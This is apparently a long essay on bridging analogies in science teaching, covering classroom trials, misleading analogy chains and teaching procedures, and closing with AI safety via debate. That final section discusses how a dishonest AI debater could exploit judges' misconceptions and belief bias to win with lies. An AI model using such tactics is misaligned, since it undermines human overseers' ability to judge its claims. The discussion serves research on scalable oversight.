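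Seven weeks later, both sections took the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test whose wrong answers reflect common misconceptions. On the third-law questions, the analogy section's score had risen from 27.6 to 53.8 per cent since the start of the course, and the other section's from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent. On the remaining questions, both sections' scores had risen from about 22 to about 27 per cent. If the analogy section had improved more because its students were keener or cleverer, it should have improved more on those questions too.

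But the sample lessons in the other section were about tree growth and rock classification, so its members may have done worse on the third law because nobody spent those ten minutes teaching it to them. It would have been fairer to give them ten minutes of clear conventional explanation of the law.

One student in the analogy section went from 20 per cent to full marks on the third-law questions but fell from 24 to 16 per cent on the others. This student had volunteered for the tug of war, then turned it into a lesson with two skateboards and taught it to a child. Preparing and giving that lesson may have helped as much as the original demonstration. Most of the 45 students had taken physics before, but they did no better on the first test than those who hadn't, so ordinary courses evidently had little lasting effect.

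MacMillan's 60 interviews in the Glasgow area also involved students whose own teachers had already taught them the topic. Thirty students worked through a chain of five analogies about what happens to momentum when a small object hits something that seems immovable. Momentum is mass times velocity, and a collision doesn't change the total. If a half-kilogram ball hits a wall at 10 metres per second and bounces back at nearly the same speed, its momentum changes by about 10 kilogram metres per second, and the wall and the Earth must take up the difference. The Earth's mass is about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, so its speed changes by

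10 ÷ (6 × 10²⁴) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻²⁴ metres per second.

As with the table, students find the correct account hard to believe because the effect is far too small to see.

The other 30 students worked through four analogies about kinetic energy, the energy an object has because it is moving. They had to explain why two vehicles lose some kinetic energy when they collide, but not when magnets push them apart before they touch.

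These interviews are much better evidence of how students think than of how much they learn. The students were volunteers who answered a stream of questions, and MacMillan had no comparison group that studied the topic in another way for the same amount of time. Since most of the students wavered between explanations, those who ended an interview with the right answer might not have given it a week later.

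Other researchers have tried the method without a comparison group. Zayyinah, Munawaroh and colleagues (2022), in *Aplikasi Bridging Analogy*, tested Indonesian pupils in the first year of lower secondary school before and after bridging lessons on heat and temperature. Gains measured this way can overstate the effect of bridging, because students usually improve with any sort of teaching. In Clement's later figures for normal forces, the bridging classes gained 54.5 points, but students on an ordinary course also gained 28.2.

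### What a fairer trial would look like

The best evidence for the method comes from two studies, both run by people connected with the Massachusetts group. The written comparison excluded the influence of teachers and classmates but had only 14 students. The classroom trial had 132 students and a delayed test, but it couldn't separate the effect of the chain from that of the rest of the lessons. Together, the studies make it likely that a well-designed chain helps high school students with normal forces, but the size of the benefit when an ordinary teacher uses one is much less certain.

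A trial could separate the effects of the lesson's ingredients by giving three sets of classes the same amount of time on the same question. The first set would discuss the full chain, the second would discuss the spring and the table for just as long but without the cases in between, and the third would get a good conventional lesson. Either all the classes or none of them would see the light beam move. Teachers who had no part in writing the lessons would teach all three versions, and students would take a test the next day and again after several months. Some questions should ask students to explain something new, such as how a rope holds up a weight, as Kapon and diSessa's interviews did.

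Such a trial would have to be much bigger than the existing ones. If the true advantage of the chain is half a standard deviation, which would still be a large effect for a teaching method, a trial that randomised students individually would need about 64 in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If the trial randomised whole classes of 25 instead, and differences between classes accounted for 15 per cent of the variation, it would need 4.6 times as many students (1 + 24 × 0.15). That is about 294 students, or 12 classes, for each version of the lesson, compared with nine classes altogether in the Massachusetts trial.

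## How a chain of analogies can end in a false conclusion

The teachers in these trials knew the right answer before they designed their lessons, so their chains led to true conclusions. A chain that leads to a false conclusion can be just as convincing. It may start from a sound anchor but extend it to a case where the intuition no longer holds, or a learner may carry over a feature of the anchor that is irrelevant to the target. A chain can also lead to the right answer for the wrong reason, as the comparison of a coil spring with a bending rod did, and the mistake may go unnoticed until someone relies on that reason.

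### From a box to a spacecraft

A chain of plausible analogies can lead to the false conclusion that a spacecraft gliding through empty space needs steady thrust to keep moving. A 20-kilogram box on a rough floor needs a steady push to keep moving at a steady speed, as anyone who has moved furniture knows. A trolley of the same mass needs a gentler push. A 20-kilogram puck on an air table also needs a push, because it still meets a little drag as it floats on a thin cushion of air. The spacecraft seems much like the puck, but it needs no thrust to keep moving because there is no drag to slow it.

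The conclusion is false. By Newton's first law, an object with no net force on it keeps moving in a straight line at the same speed. The box, the trolley and the puck need a push only because something is slowing them down, and the push has to balance that drag:

push = *μmg*.

Here *μ* is the coefficient of friction, the drag as a fraction of the object's weight. If the push stops, the object slows at *μg*, so from a speed *v* it coasts a distance of *v*²/(2*μg*). The table uses illustrative values of *μ* and a speed of 2 metres per second.

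| Case | *μ* | Push needed | Distance it coasts without a push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box on a floor | 0.4 | 78 newtons | 0.5 metres |
| Trolley | 0.02 | 4 newtons | 10 metres |
| Puck on an air table | 0.001 | 0.2 newtons | 200 metres |
| Spacecraft | 0 | 0 newtons | No limit |

The statement "It needs a push" is true of the box, the trolley and the puck, but false of the spacecraft. It becomes false at the step where the push changes least. The push falls by 74 newtons between the box and the trolley, but by only 0.2 newtons between the puck and the spacecraft.

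A general test for a chain is to ask at each step whether the quantity at issue stays the same. In the chain from the spring to the table, the supports get stiffer but the upward push stays at 9.8 newtons. In this chain, the push at issue changes at the first step. Putting the load on wheels divides it by 20, and floating the load on air divides it by 20 again. The test therefore gives a warning while the answers are still true.

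The same four cases make a good argument for the opposite conclusion if we ask how much push each object needs instead of whether it needs one. The less friction there is, the less push the object needs, so an object with no friction should need none. Galileo made a similar argument using balls rolling up gentler and gentler slopes.

The test doesn't require much physics, since a student can feel that the trolley is easier to push than the box. But the student also has to decide what the decline means. Someone who thinks that motion itself uses up force, a belief that works well enough for pushing a wheelbarrow, could conclude that the spacecraft needs a very small thrust to hold a steady speed. In fact, a steady thrust of 0.2 newtons would make a 20-kilogram spacecraft more than 800 metres per second faster every day.

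### Heaps and slippery slopes

Adding more cases between the puck and the spacecraft would not expose the mistake. Suppose each new surface has half the friction of the one before. After *n* steps from the box, the push in newtons is

78 ÷ 2ⁿ,

which gets as small as anyone likes but never reaches zero. "It needs a push" is then true at every step, however long the chain. The spacecraft is the limit that the series approaches, and a statement can be true of every case in a series and false at the limit. The amount of push causes no such trouble, because it shrinks smoothly towards zero, and zero is the right answer for the spacecraft. The argument about the doughnut with corners also relied on a limit, but it was safe because it followed an amount, the volume.

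The chain resembles the sorites paradox, which goes back to the Greek philosopher Eubulides and is named after the Greek word for a heap. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain away from a heap still leaves a heap. Repeating that step enough times leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

Nobody can say which grain made the difference because "heap" is a vague word, but "needs a push" stops being true exactly where the friction reaches zero. The series of ever thicker boards is closer to a true sorites, since there is no sharp line between visible and invisible bending. Some philosophers hold that each step of a sorites is slightly less than fully true and that the shortfalls add up, much as small doubts about the steps of a chain of analogies can.

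Slippery-slope arguments also move by small steps. Suppose a teacher refuses an essay that is one day late, arguing that accepting it would eventually leave the school with no deadlines. The teacher could be predicting that each concession will cause the next, in which case every step has to be likely. Or the teacher could mean that there is no principled place to stop, since an essay two days late is hardly worse than one a day late.

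The argument that there is no place to stop has the same form as some good bridging arguments. In Galileo's thread argument, a defender of Aristotle must say where to stop, and the challenge works because Aristotle's theory implies a large jump in speed. The same challenge fails against deadlines because a school can choose a cut-off. The cut-off is partly arbitrary, but an essay a month late is still much later than one a day late.

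Good and bad chains can have the same form, so form alone can't distinguish them. In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), the philosopher Paul Bartha proposed two requirements for a plausible analogy. First, the features the two cases share must be clearly connected, within the base, to the feature that the argument carries over to the target. Second, there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference that would break it.

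The spring meets the first requirement because squashing it makes it push back. It meets the second if a table can also be squashed a little. The box needs a push because of friction, and the spacecraft has no friction, so that analogy fails. But a student who thinks the box needs a push simply because it is moving will think the analogy holds, since the spacecraft is also moving. Bartha's requirements help only someone who has correctly identified the cause in the base, and even then they test only whether an analogy is plausible, so its conclusion may still be false.

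### Plumbing and the heart

Medical students learn about the body through many analogies, and these analogies cause some of their mistakes. In *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988) describe eight ways this happens, based on open-ended discussions with medical students. The researchers also found some of the same mistakes among physicians and in popular textbooks.

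| Source of the error | Medical example |
|---|---|
| A prominent feature of the base distorts related ideas about the target | Household pipes are rigid, so students treat everything that opposes blood flow as a kind of resistance |
| The base lacks something important | Tap water has a steady pressure behind it, so students leave out how each heartbeat accelerates the blood |
| Students add a feature that the target doesn't have | An overstretched muscle fibre pulls less, so students think an overfilled heart must pump less |
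| Students assume a feature is the same in both | Skeletal muscle fibres always work at full activation, so students ignore changes in the activation of heart muscle |
| The analogy describes appearances but not causes | A failing heart looks like a saggy balloon, so students assume that stretching made it fail |
| The analogy has the wrong level of detail | Students picture whole soap bubbles, but need to know what happens inside a bubble's wall to understand the air sacs of the lungs |
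| A technical term has an everyday meaning | "Compliance" means the stretchiness of a blood vessel, but students picture vessels giving in or obeying orders |
| A loose description suggests the wrong picture | Teachers call the time between beats "run-off", so students forget that the artery walls are pushing the blood along |

The plumbing example is subtle because the students know that blood vessels stretch. Three things oppose the flow of blood. The first is resistance, which depends mainly on the vessel's width, and the comparison with pipes explains it well. The other two arise because the heart pumps in pulses, so each beat has to stretch the vessel walls and set a mass of blood moving. Students tend to ignore these two or treat them as forms of resistance, saying, for instance, that stretchiness matters because it changes the vessel's width. They also confuse the density of blood,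 which affects how hard it is to accelerate, with its viscosity, which affects resistance.

The mistake about heart failure starts from a real similarity. A single muscle fibre pulls harder as it is stretched, up to a plateau, and then more weakly if the stretching continues. The heart also pumps more blood the more it fills, up to a plateau. The two graphs look alike up to that point, and students add the fibre's final decline to the heart's graph. They conclude that a failing heart has stretched too far, so it pumps less, blood builds up and stretches it further, and so on.

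According to Spiro and colleagues, limits in the living body keep the heart from reaching any such decline. The heart muscle weakens because the processes that activate it break down, and the enlargement comes afterwards, so the students have reversed cause and effect. But failing hearts often are enlarged, so the theory seems to be confirmed whenever a student sees one. This is another correct prediction made for the wrong reason, and the reason matters to a doctor deciding what to treat.

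Students generally come up with the comparison between the heart and the single fibre themselves. Spiro and colleagues suggest that it attracts them because the graphs match, both cases involve "muscle", people expect a whole to behave like its parts, and students can reuse a mechanism they have already learned. Each reason makes the others look more significant, so students mistakenly treat them as separate evidence. For example, the belief that all muscles are alike leads students to ignore activation, which removes the main rival to the stretching theory.

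Spiro and colleagues report that misconceptions of this kind occur even when teachers and textbooks stress an analogy's limits. They don't compare students who received warnings with students who didn't, so the warnings may have prevented some errors. The plumbing example suggests why a warning might still fail. Students already know that blood vessels aren't rigid, but they need to hear what follows from it, that resistance is only part of what opposes the flow.

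### Living atoms and a fire in the cell

Younger students sometimes carry over features of an analogy that teachers wouldn't expect. In 1996, Harrison and Treagust, Australian researchers in science education, published a study of students in grades 8 to 10. According to Clement's summary, many thought that atoms are alive and divide like cells. Harrison and Treagust blamed the analogies used in teaching.

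Harrison's (1996) doctoral thesis, *Conceptual change in secondary chemistry*, gives a more modest account, based on interviews with 48 students in the same grades. Some of them confused atoms with cells because both have a nucleus. Others thought that electron "shells" enclose and protect the atom. Words can evidently cause such confusion without a teacher drawing any comparison. In an interview on the website Science-Education-Research, a pupil who had met the word "nucleus" in two subjects wondered whether there was a link, and described the nucleus of a cell as something like its brain.

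The philosopher Mary Hesse divided the features of an analogy into positive ones, which the two cases share, negative ones, which they don't, and neutral ones, whose status is still unknown. Scientists can use the neutral features to suggest new research. A chemistry teacher knows that reproduction is a negative feature in any comparison between atoms and cells, but it is neutral to a student who has just heard that both have a nucleus. The student who guesses that atoms reproduce is making reasonable use of the analogy.

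Else, Clement and Ramirez (2003), in *Should Different Types of Analogies Be Treated Differently in Instruction?*, recorded similar mistakes in American seventh-grade classes learning how cells get energy. One lesson compared this process to a fire, because both use fuel and oxygen and give off energy, carbon dioxide and water. A student called out, "I know why they need the water! To put out the fire!" The student had apparently imagined a small fire inside the cell and then found a use for the water.

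Else and colleagues call the transfer of a feature that the target lacks "overmapping". They distinguish it from matching a feature to the wrong part of the target, as students did when they mixed up which part of a cell corresponds to which part of a school. Students can also fail to transfer a feature they should. Most didn't infer from the fire that the cell produces water, and so couldn't name water as one of its products. Some students also keep picturing the target as part of the base. After one teacher improvised a comparison between mitochondria (the parts of the cell that release energy) and pizza, a number of students went on picturing mitochondria as pizza.

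Even an analogy that has worked elsewhere can mislead a particular class. Students often think that a bulb uses up electric current. Harrison and Treagust (2006), in *Teaching and Learning with Analogies*, describe a teacher, Sally, who compared the current to a train on a loop. The train picks up passengers (energy) at the battery and drops them off at the bulb, but is never used up. Partway through, Sally realised that the class was learning that current stops, because the train stops at stations. She told the students what was wrong with the analogy and went back to an ordinary explanation.

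### Using analogies with different faults

Spiro and colleagues propose correcting a misleading analogy with another that is right where the earlier one is wrong. Their main example is how a muscle fibre shortens. Inside the fibre, tiny arms on one set of filaments grip neighbouring filaments and pull them towards the middle.

Teachers often compare the arms to a rowing crew. This conveys that many small arms move back and forth, but it also suggests that they all pull at once and in the same direction. Spiro and colleagues first split the crew into two halves that face each other and row towards the middle. But oars slip through water, whereas the arms hold on to what they pull, so the next comparison is with a turnbuckle, a threaded device that draws two rods together. A woven finger trap, which tightens when someone pulls on it, then shows that the fibre can stretch only so far. Finally,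 a galley where someone calls out which rowers should row corrects the idea that all the arms pull at once.

Students learn to combine these images and focus on whichever one suits the question. When Spiro and colleagues published the proposal, they had used the method informally and thought it worked, but had not completed any formal tests.

Later evidence is encouraging but limited. Clement reports that a 2005 study by Chiu and Lin found several analogies significantly more effective than one if they dealt with different aspects of the target, but no better than one if they were similar. In Harrison's thesis, six Year 11 students worked with multiple models of atoms and molecules over 40 weeks of chemistry. Three came to treat the models as tools for thinking instead of pictures of reality. Harrison was also their teacher and had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much the multiple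 models contributed.

Using more analogies also gives students more to misunderstand. Harrison and Treagust watched a teacher explain chemical equilibrium over three lessons with nine analogies, including a school dance and a busy highway. They warn that without help, students can form a different misconception from each analogy, and that those who expect a single right explanation may be confused. They advise teachers to discuss the analogies one by one and then together.

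Having several cases does not protect a bridging chain in this way, because the cases are chosen to be alike and can therefore share a fault. Friction also slows a sledge and a skateboard, so adding them to the box and the trolley would make the false conclusion about the spacecraft more convincing. A gliding puck would be a more useful addition, because it keeps moving with nobody pushing it.

### Saying where the analogy breaks down

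The education researcher Shawn Glynn developed a procedure called Teaching with Analogies, which makes the limits of an analogy a regular part of the lesson. The guides to it from CSUN and USC, two universities in California, give six steps:

1. Introduce the target.
2. Remind students of what they know about the base.
3. Identify the relevant features of both.
4. Connect the features that are similar.
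5. Say where the analogy breaks down.
6. Draw conclusions about the target.

The USC guide uses a Lego brick as the base and a cell as the target. In the fourth step, a teacher could say that both are small units that make up larger structures. In the fifth, the teacher could say that a cell, unlike a brick, is alive and can divide. For the puck and the spacecraft, the teacher would say in the fifth step that the puck still meets a little drag and the spacecraft meets none.

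Harrison and Treagust say that teachers regularly forget one or more of the steps, which they find understandable in a busy classroom. Treagust and colleagues devised a simpler guide. The teacher plans the analogy before the lesson, discusses with the class how the two cases are alike and unlike, and afterwards considers what to change. In Harrison and Treagust's experience, students develop fewer misconceptions when their teachers use this guide.

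Gray and Holyoak's *Teaching by Analogy* also recommends pointing out an analogy's limits. It describes a 1990 trial in which high school students learned about the cell by comparing it to a factory. Students who got a picture, a study guide and an explanation of which parts correspond did better on a test than students who got only the study guide or an ordinary textbook chapter. The result supports explaining an analogy fully, but it doesn't isolate the effect of saying where the analogy fails. Gray and Holyoak add that analogies may harm weaker students, because comparing two cases takes up attention they need for the material. Listing the analogy's exceptions could take up more of that attention.

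The fifth step also requires the teacher to foresee the mistake. Few teachers would think to mention that the cell doesn't contain a fire for its water to put out. Clement notes that students may still draw false conclusions when a teacher follows Glynn's procedure. If students say what they think follows from an analogy, as the student with the fire did, the teacher has a chance to catch errors that nobody predicted.

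### Showing students a surprising result

A discrepant event can directly contradict a false conclusion. In the spacecraft example, the teacher could shove the puck and let go. With the drag in the table, a puck moving at 2 metres per second would lose only about half a per cent of its speed crossing a 2-metre air table. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the puck needs a steady push to keep moving, but a student can still say that the puck carries the push along with it.

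Experiments with discrepant events have had mixed results. Clement describes a 2005 study by Tsai and Chang of ninth-graders, who often think that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun. Some of the students explained the seasons in their own words before learning that the Earth is farther away during the northern summer. A comparison group did nearly as well immediately after the teaching, but had returned to its old misconceptions by a later test.

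However, when Johsua and Dupin showed students measurements of equal current on both sides of a bulb, very few stopped believing that the bulb uses up current. A significant number changed their minds after discussing an analogy with a train on a circular track, much like the one that failed in Sally's class. Clement also cites research in which students ignored surprising results or saw no conflict with their beliefs. In another study he cites, successful students enjoyed such conflicts, while unsuccessful ones tried to avoid them. In a thesis, Harrison found no direct support for the common view that students must become dissatisfied with an idea before they change it.

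Clement argues for using both surprising results and analogies, as the Massachusetts lessons did. A surprising result can make students doubt an idea without giving them anything to replace it. An analogy can supply the replacement but may leave the old idea intact, so students could return to it later.

Neither the puck nor the ammeter would help someone who has the right answer for the wrong reason, because the result wouldn't surprise them. Nelmes's pupils, who became surer of a correct explanation through analogies they hadn't noticed, couldn't say what their reasons were. When students can state their reasons, a teacher can look for a case where the right and wrong reasons lead to different predictions. If stretching causes heart failure, the heart should enlarge before it weakens, whereas in Spiro and colleagues' account it weakens first. One student may say that a box needs a push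 because it is moving, and another may say it's because the floor rubs against it. They agree about the box on the floor, but if the same box slides at the same speed on ice, only the second student has a reason to expect it to need less of a push.

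## Whether AI debaters can find and extend a judge's correct intuitions

A teacher can ask students for their reasons and change the lesson if the reasons are bad. An AI system arguing for a true but hard-to-believe answer has a similar job, but in many forms of debate it can't ask the judge anything.

### How debate works

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train the systems by having them play this zero-sum game against each other many times.

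"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which a judge asks where to go on holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first debater then says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought about the passport, but a debater who wants to win has a reason to mention it.

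The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues say that experiments are needed to find out whether the claim is true in any given setting.

Debate can also break a question that is too big for the judge into smaller ones. Suppose a debater gives a total for the prime numbers below a million. The judge can't count them, but can ask the debater for the count in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. After about 20 halvings, the debaters are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

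Irving and colleagues use this kind of argument to show which problems debate could settle in theory. If the debaters played perfectly, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checked a single system's answers could settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify.

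### When the judge starts out wrong

The argument about primes depends on the judge answering the last small question correctly. In the example of the book on the table, the debaters can narrow their dispute to whether a table can push, but most beginners will wrongly side with the debater who says it can't, and narrowing the dispute further won't change that question.

Irving and colleagues raise this problem when they ask what happens if a debater opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. The opponent's reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. People are also subject to belief bias, a tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion rather than by its logic.

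Their one experiment suggests how a dishonest debater would use a judge's weaknesses. The judge was a program that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Each debater named a digit, and they took turns revealing pixels of the image. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9 per cent when the debaters chose the six. Most of the successful lies were of a few kinds, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. A liar does best where the judge makes the same mistake repeatedly, as people with a common misconception do.

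Judges' misconceptions could also spoil the training. Both debaters are free to choose their answers, so if judges keep ruling that tables don't push, the debaters will learn to give that answer.

Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, choosing better ones, teaching them, or finding out which questions they can't judge reliably. They also expect skilled debaters to look for ways to influence judges' belief bias, which would help if reducing it is easier than increasing it. A chain of analogies is one way to reduce it, because it gives the judge a series of small questions they can get right.

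### A chain for the Monty Hall problem

The Monty Hall problem would be a good test case outside physics. A contestant picks one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and the others hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat, then lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times out of three, but most people think the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the car, and they stay with their first choice. *Responses to Modified Monty Hall Dilemmas* (Watzek, Whitham and colleagues, 2018) cites 13 earlier studies in which an average of 85.5 per cent stayed.

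In the Monty Hall problem, a debater defending the wrong answer can argue in one sentence that there are two doors and one car, so the odds are even. The honest debater could borrow a reply from the magazine columnist Marilyn vos Savant, quoted in *The Collapsing Choice Theory* (Stibel, Dror and Ben-Zeev, 2008). If there were a million doors, and after you picked one the host opened all the others except number 777,777, most people would want to switch.

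A chain could start from 100 doors and go through 10 to reach 3. With *n* doors, the first pick is right with probability 1/*n*. The host then opens all but one of the other doors and never reveals the car, so switching wins whenever the first pick was wrong. The probability of that is

(*n* − 1)/*n*.

| Doors | Staying wins | Switching wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (anchor) | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 10 (bridging case) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
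| 3 (target) | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The advantage of switching shrinks at every step, just as the push shrank between the box and the spacecraft, so a careful judge should ask whether it disappears before the chain reaches three doors. It doesn't, because switching is better for any *n* above 2. The conclusion first fails one step past the end of the chain, at two doors, where the host has nothing to open and the odds are even.

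The debater can answer this worry by pointing out that, in all three cases, switching wins exactly when the first pick was wrong. The judge then only has to see that a first pick from three doors is wrong more often than right.

A judge can also accept the 100-door case for a bad reason. Suppose the host doesn't know where the car is, opens 98 doors at random, and happens to reveal only goats. Over 100 games with this host, the contestant's first pick is right about once. In the other 99, the host has a 1 in 99 chance of leaving the car's door closed, so that also happens about once. When the open doors all show goats, the two remaining doors are therefore equally likely to hide the car. A judge who would still be sure about switching was impressed by the number of open doors and hadn't noticed that the host's knowledge matters. This is the opposite of a brittle anchor, since the intuition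 stays the same after a change that should have altered it.

### Do more doors help?

People find the game easier with more doors. Chen and Wang (2020), in *A Modified Monty Hall Problem*, had 20 students play 15 rounds with 100 doors and then 15 with three. In the first round 90 per cent of them switched, and within three rounds all of them did. After moving to three doors, they switched 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent in the same rounds for another 20 students who had played with three doors throughout.

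That is some evidence that the easy case helps with the hard one. But the students learned after every round whether they had won, so they may have picked up a winning habit without seeing why it works. Three-quarters of them had also come across a similar game before. A 9-point gap between two groups of 20 is not very secure, even with 15 choices per student.

In *Perceptions and Probabilities*, Southern, Stagner Bodily and colleagues (2022) removed the extra reward for switching when there are more doors. Their 112 students played on a computer where switching won 67 per cent of the time, whether the screen showed three squares or eight. Students who went from three squares to eight switched about 7 per cent more often, and kept this up when they went back to three. However, their switching rate never differed significantly from that of students who saw three squares throughout.

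A debater has to persuade the judge with words, and the results for written puzzles are worse. Watzek and colleagues let 100 students play up to 500 rounds with three or eight doors, and the students learned to switch nearly every time. The researchers then gave a written version of the puzzle to these students and to others who had done unrelated tasks. Of the 162 who didn't already know the puzzle, only 19.8 per cent chose to switch. It made little difference which game they had played, or whether the written puzzle had three doors or eight. If eight doors are no more convincing than three in writing, the 10-door case may not work as a bridge unless the judge has just thought about the 100-door case.

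People can also make better choices without understanding the problem better. Stibel and colleagues found that people were more willing to switch when there were more boxes to choose from, but still judged the odds to be even. They suggest that people lump the unchosen boxes together and give the whole group more weight. Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues found much the same pattern in their 2018 review of 26 articles, *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma*. In one of the experiments they cover, however, people who saw 10 or 50 options gave the right odds significantly more often than people who saw three.

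The wording of the debate question therefore matters. A judge with a vague feeling in favour of switching will reach the right verdict if the debaters argue about whether the contestant should switch. But if they argue about whether switching improves the odds, the same judge may side with the debater who says it doesn't.

Explanations seem to improve understanding more than extra doors do. Saenen and colleagues describe an experiment by Burns and Wieth that used boxers. You back one of three boxers, the other two fight, and you may then switch to the winner. If the best boxer always wins, switching is right whenever your first choice wasn't the best. People who worked through problems like this, with explanations of why switching is right, later switched and gave the correct odds more often in the standard puzzle. The training combined analogies with explanations, so we can't tell from the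 experiment how much the analogies contributed.

An honest debater might do better without any analogy. Wilcox (2024), in *Likelihood neglect bias and the mental simulations approach*, taught people to imagine playing the game 30 times. You always pick door A, and the car is behind each door in 10 games. When it is behind A, the host opens B in five games and C in five. When it is behind B, the host has to open C in all 10. So the host opens C in 15 games, and the car is behind B in 10 of those, which gives odds of two to one for switching.

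This method greatly increased the number of correct answers. It also helped with a modified puzzle where two popular explanations did not. One of those explanations is that the two unchosen doors together have a two-thirds chance of hiding the prize, and that this whole chance passes to the one that stays closed. Wilcox compares such reasoning to a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. For example, if the host always opens door C when possible, then seeing C open leaves A and B equally likely. Someone who counts imagined games will notice this, but the popular explanation still gives two-thirds.

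These experiments test only parts of the chain, because none of them used argument to lead people from 100 doors to 10 and then to 3.

### What a debater would have to do

To use a chain on a particular judge, a debater has to do four things:

1. Find something relevant that the judge already believes, correctly and with confidence.
2. Choose an anchor whose intuition survives small changes.
3. Build the steps from the anchor to the target.
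4. Check that the judge accepts each step before moving on to the next.

A debater can build the steps from knowledge of the subject alone. The rest depends on the judge, and the rules of the debate determine how much the debater can learn about the judge.

In Irving and colleagues' basic game, the judge watches and then picks a winner. Carro, Mester and colleagues used similar rules in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Each debater wrote three statements of up to 100 words without knowing what the judge believed, and the judge read the finished debate. Under these rules, a debater can ask a rhetorical question about 100 doors but never finds out how the judge would answer.

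Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, gave the judge a turn to question the debaters at the end of each of three rounds. A debater could use its own turn to ask whether the judge would switch with 100 doors, and the judge could reply. But the debaters could respond to only the first two replies, because the third would come after they had finished. Two replies are too few to test an anchor and then check two further steps, even if the judge has no questions of their own.

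A debater who can't ask has to rely on what works for most people, as a teacher does when using a case that passes the 70 per cent mark. It could also offer more than one anchor. If the 100 doors and the boxers each work for 70 per cent of judges, and the two are independent, at least one of them will work for

1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91,

or 91 per cent. If the same people reject both, the figure stays at 70. With only 300 words in total, the debater would also have less room to explain either.

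Debaters might learn to use good anchors in training even if no one explicitly asks for them. A system rewarded for winning debates before thousands of judges should come to favor cases that many judges find obvious. But the same reward would also teach a system defending a false answer which intuitions are easiest to misuse.

### Can language models tell what someone believes?

Most of the relevant research comes from education. In *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) built a system that identifies a student's likely misconceptions from a conversation with a tutor. One language model proposes possible misconceptions, the system selects those that best match the conversation, and another model ranks them. This worked better than the simpler methods they compared it with, and models they had trained for the task could outperform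 larger commercial ones. However, the system needs a conversation to work from, and a debater doesn't have one if the judge stays silent.

*What Don't You Understand?* (2026) describes using language models on quiz questions, students' answers and lecture transcripts to find out what large classes misunderstand. This method would suit a debater who doesn't know the judge and wants to know which mistakes are common.

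Both projects look for misconceptions, but a debater also needs to know what the judge gets right. A debater who knows that the judge is wrong about the table still doesn't know whether the spring would be an anchor for that judge, and has to ask or guess.

Debaters could practise on simulated judges, but the simulations may lack the correct intuitions that bridging depends on. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to imitate a student with one misconception applied it too widely and got worse at problems they should have solved correctly. A simulated student like that might treat a spring as "in the way" too. A debater practising on it would then have no anchor to start from and would learn that bridging doesn't work. Models trained on ten misconceptions at once kept their ability to solve problems correctly, but they represent a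 tutor's knowledge of many students rather than one person's thinking.

### Can they write good analogies?

Language models can write analogies that teachers find useful. In *Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (2025), a physics teacher and a biology teacher each taught one class with analogies written by a model and another without them. Both thought the class with analogies took part more and did better homework. The physics teacher noticed that the class without analogies confused average speed with instantaneous speed. In biology, a comparison with stacked wool helped students follow a video about how proteins fold, and most of them could summarise in their own words what proteins do, while many students in the other class copied from the textbook.

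The biology teacher saw no clear difference for simpler ideas, and the physics teacher doubted that the analogies would help much with very abstract ones. The teachers knew which class had received the analogies, so their impressions may be too favourable. They could also drop an unsuitable analogy or explain it further, whereas a judge would get analogies directly from the debater.

These were also single analogies for ideas that students found unfamiliar or complicated, not chains of analogies for ideas that students rejected. A model that is good at finding vivid comparisons might still choose a brittle one. If it learned from what experts write, it could also misjudge what beginners find obvious, as the experts did with the fist and the wall.

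### Debates before judges with mistaken beliefs

Debate experiments up to 2024 mostly tested whether debate could make up for what judges didn't know. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Without such an advantage, debate didn't consistently do better than letting judges answer on their own. More recent experiments have studied judges who already hold a view.

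Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 judges, 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed factual claims about the disease before and after hearing from AI advisers that could cite sources. They heard a debate in 448 sessions. In another 448, a single adviser argued for an answer that was right about half the time, a format called consultancy.

| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
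|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. The paper's headline figures, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are the differences between final scores after debate and after consultancy. The difference for sceptics was small enough to be due to chance.

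The two groups' starting scores were nearly the same, so sceptics were hardly more likely to be wrong about a given claim. The judges who began with the wrong answer are more informative. Ordinary debate corrected 61.5 per cent of those who weren't confident, but only 33.3 per cent of those who were. Bridging analogies are meant to correct confident mistakes like these.

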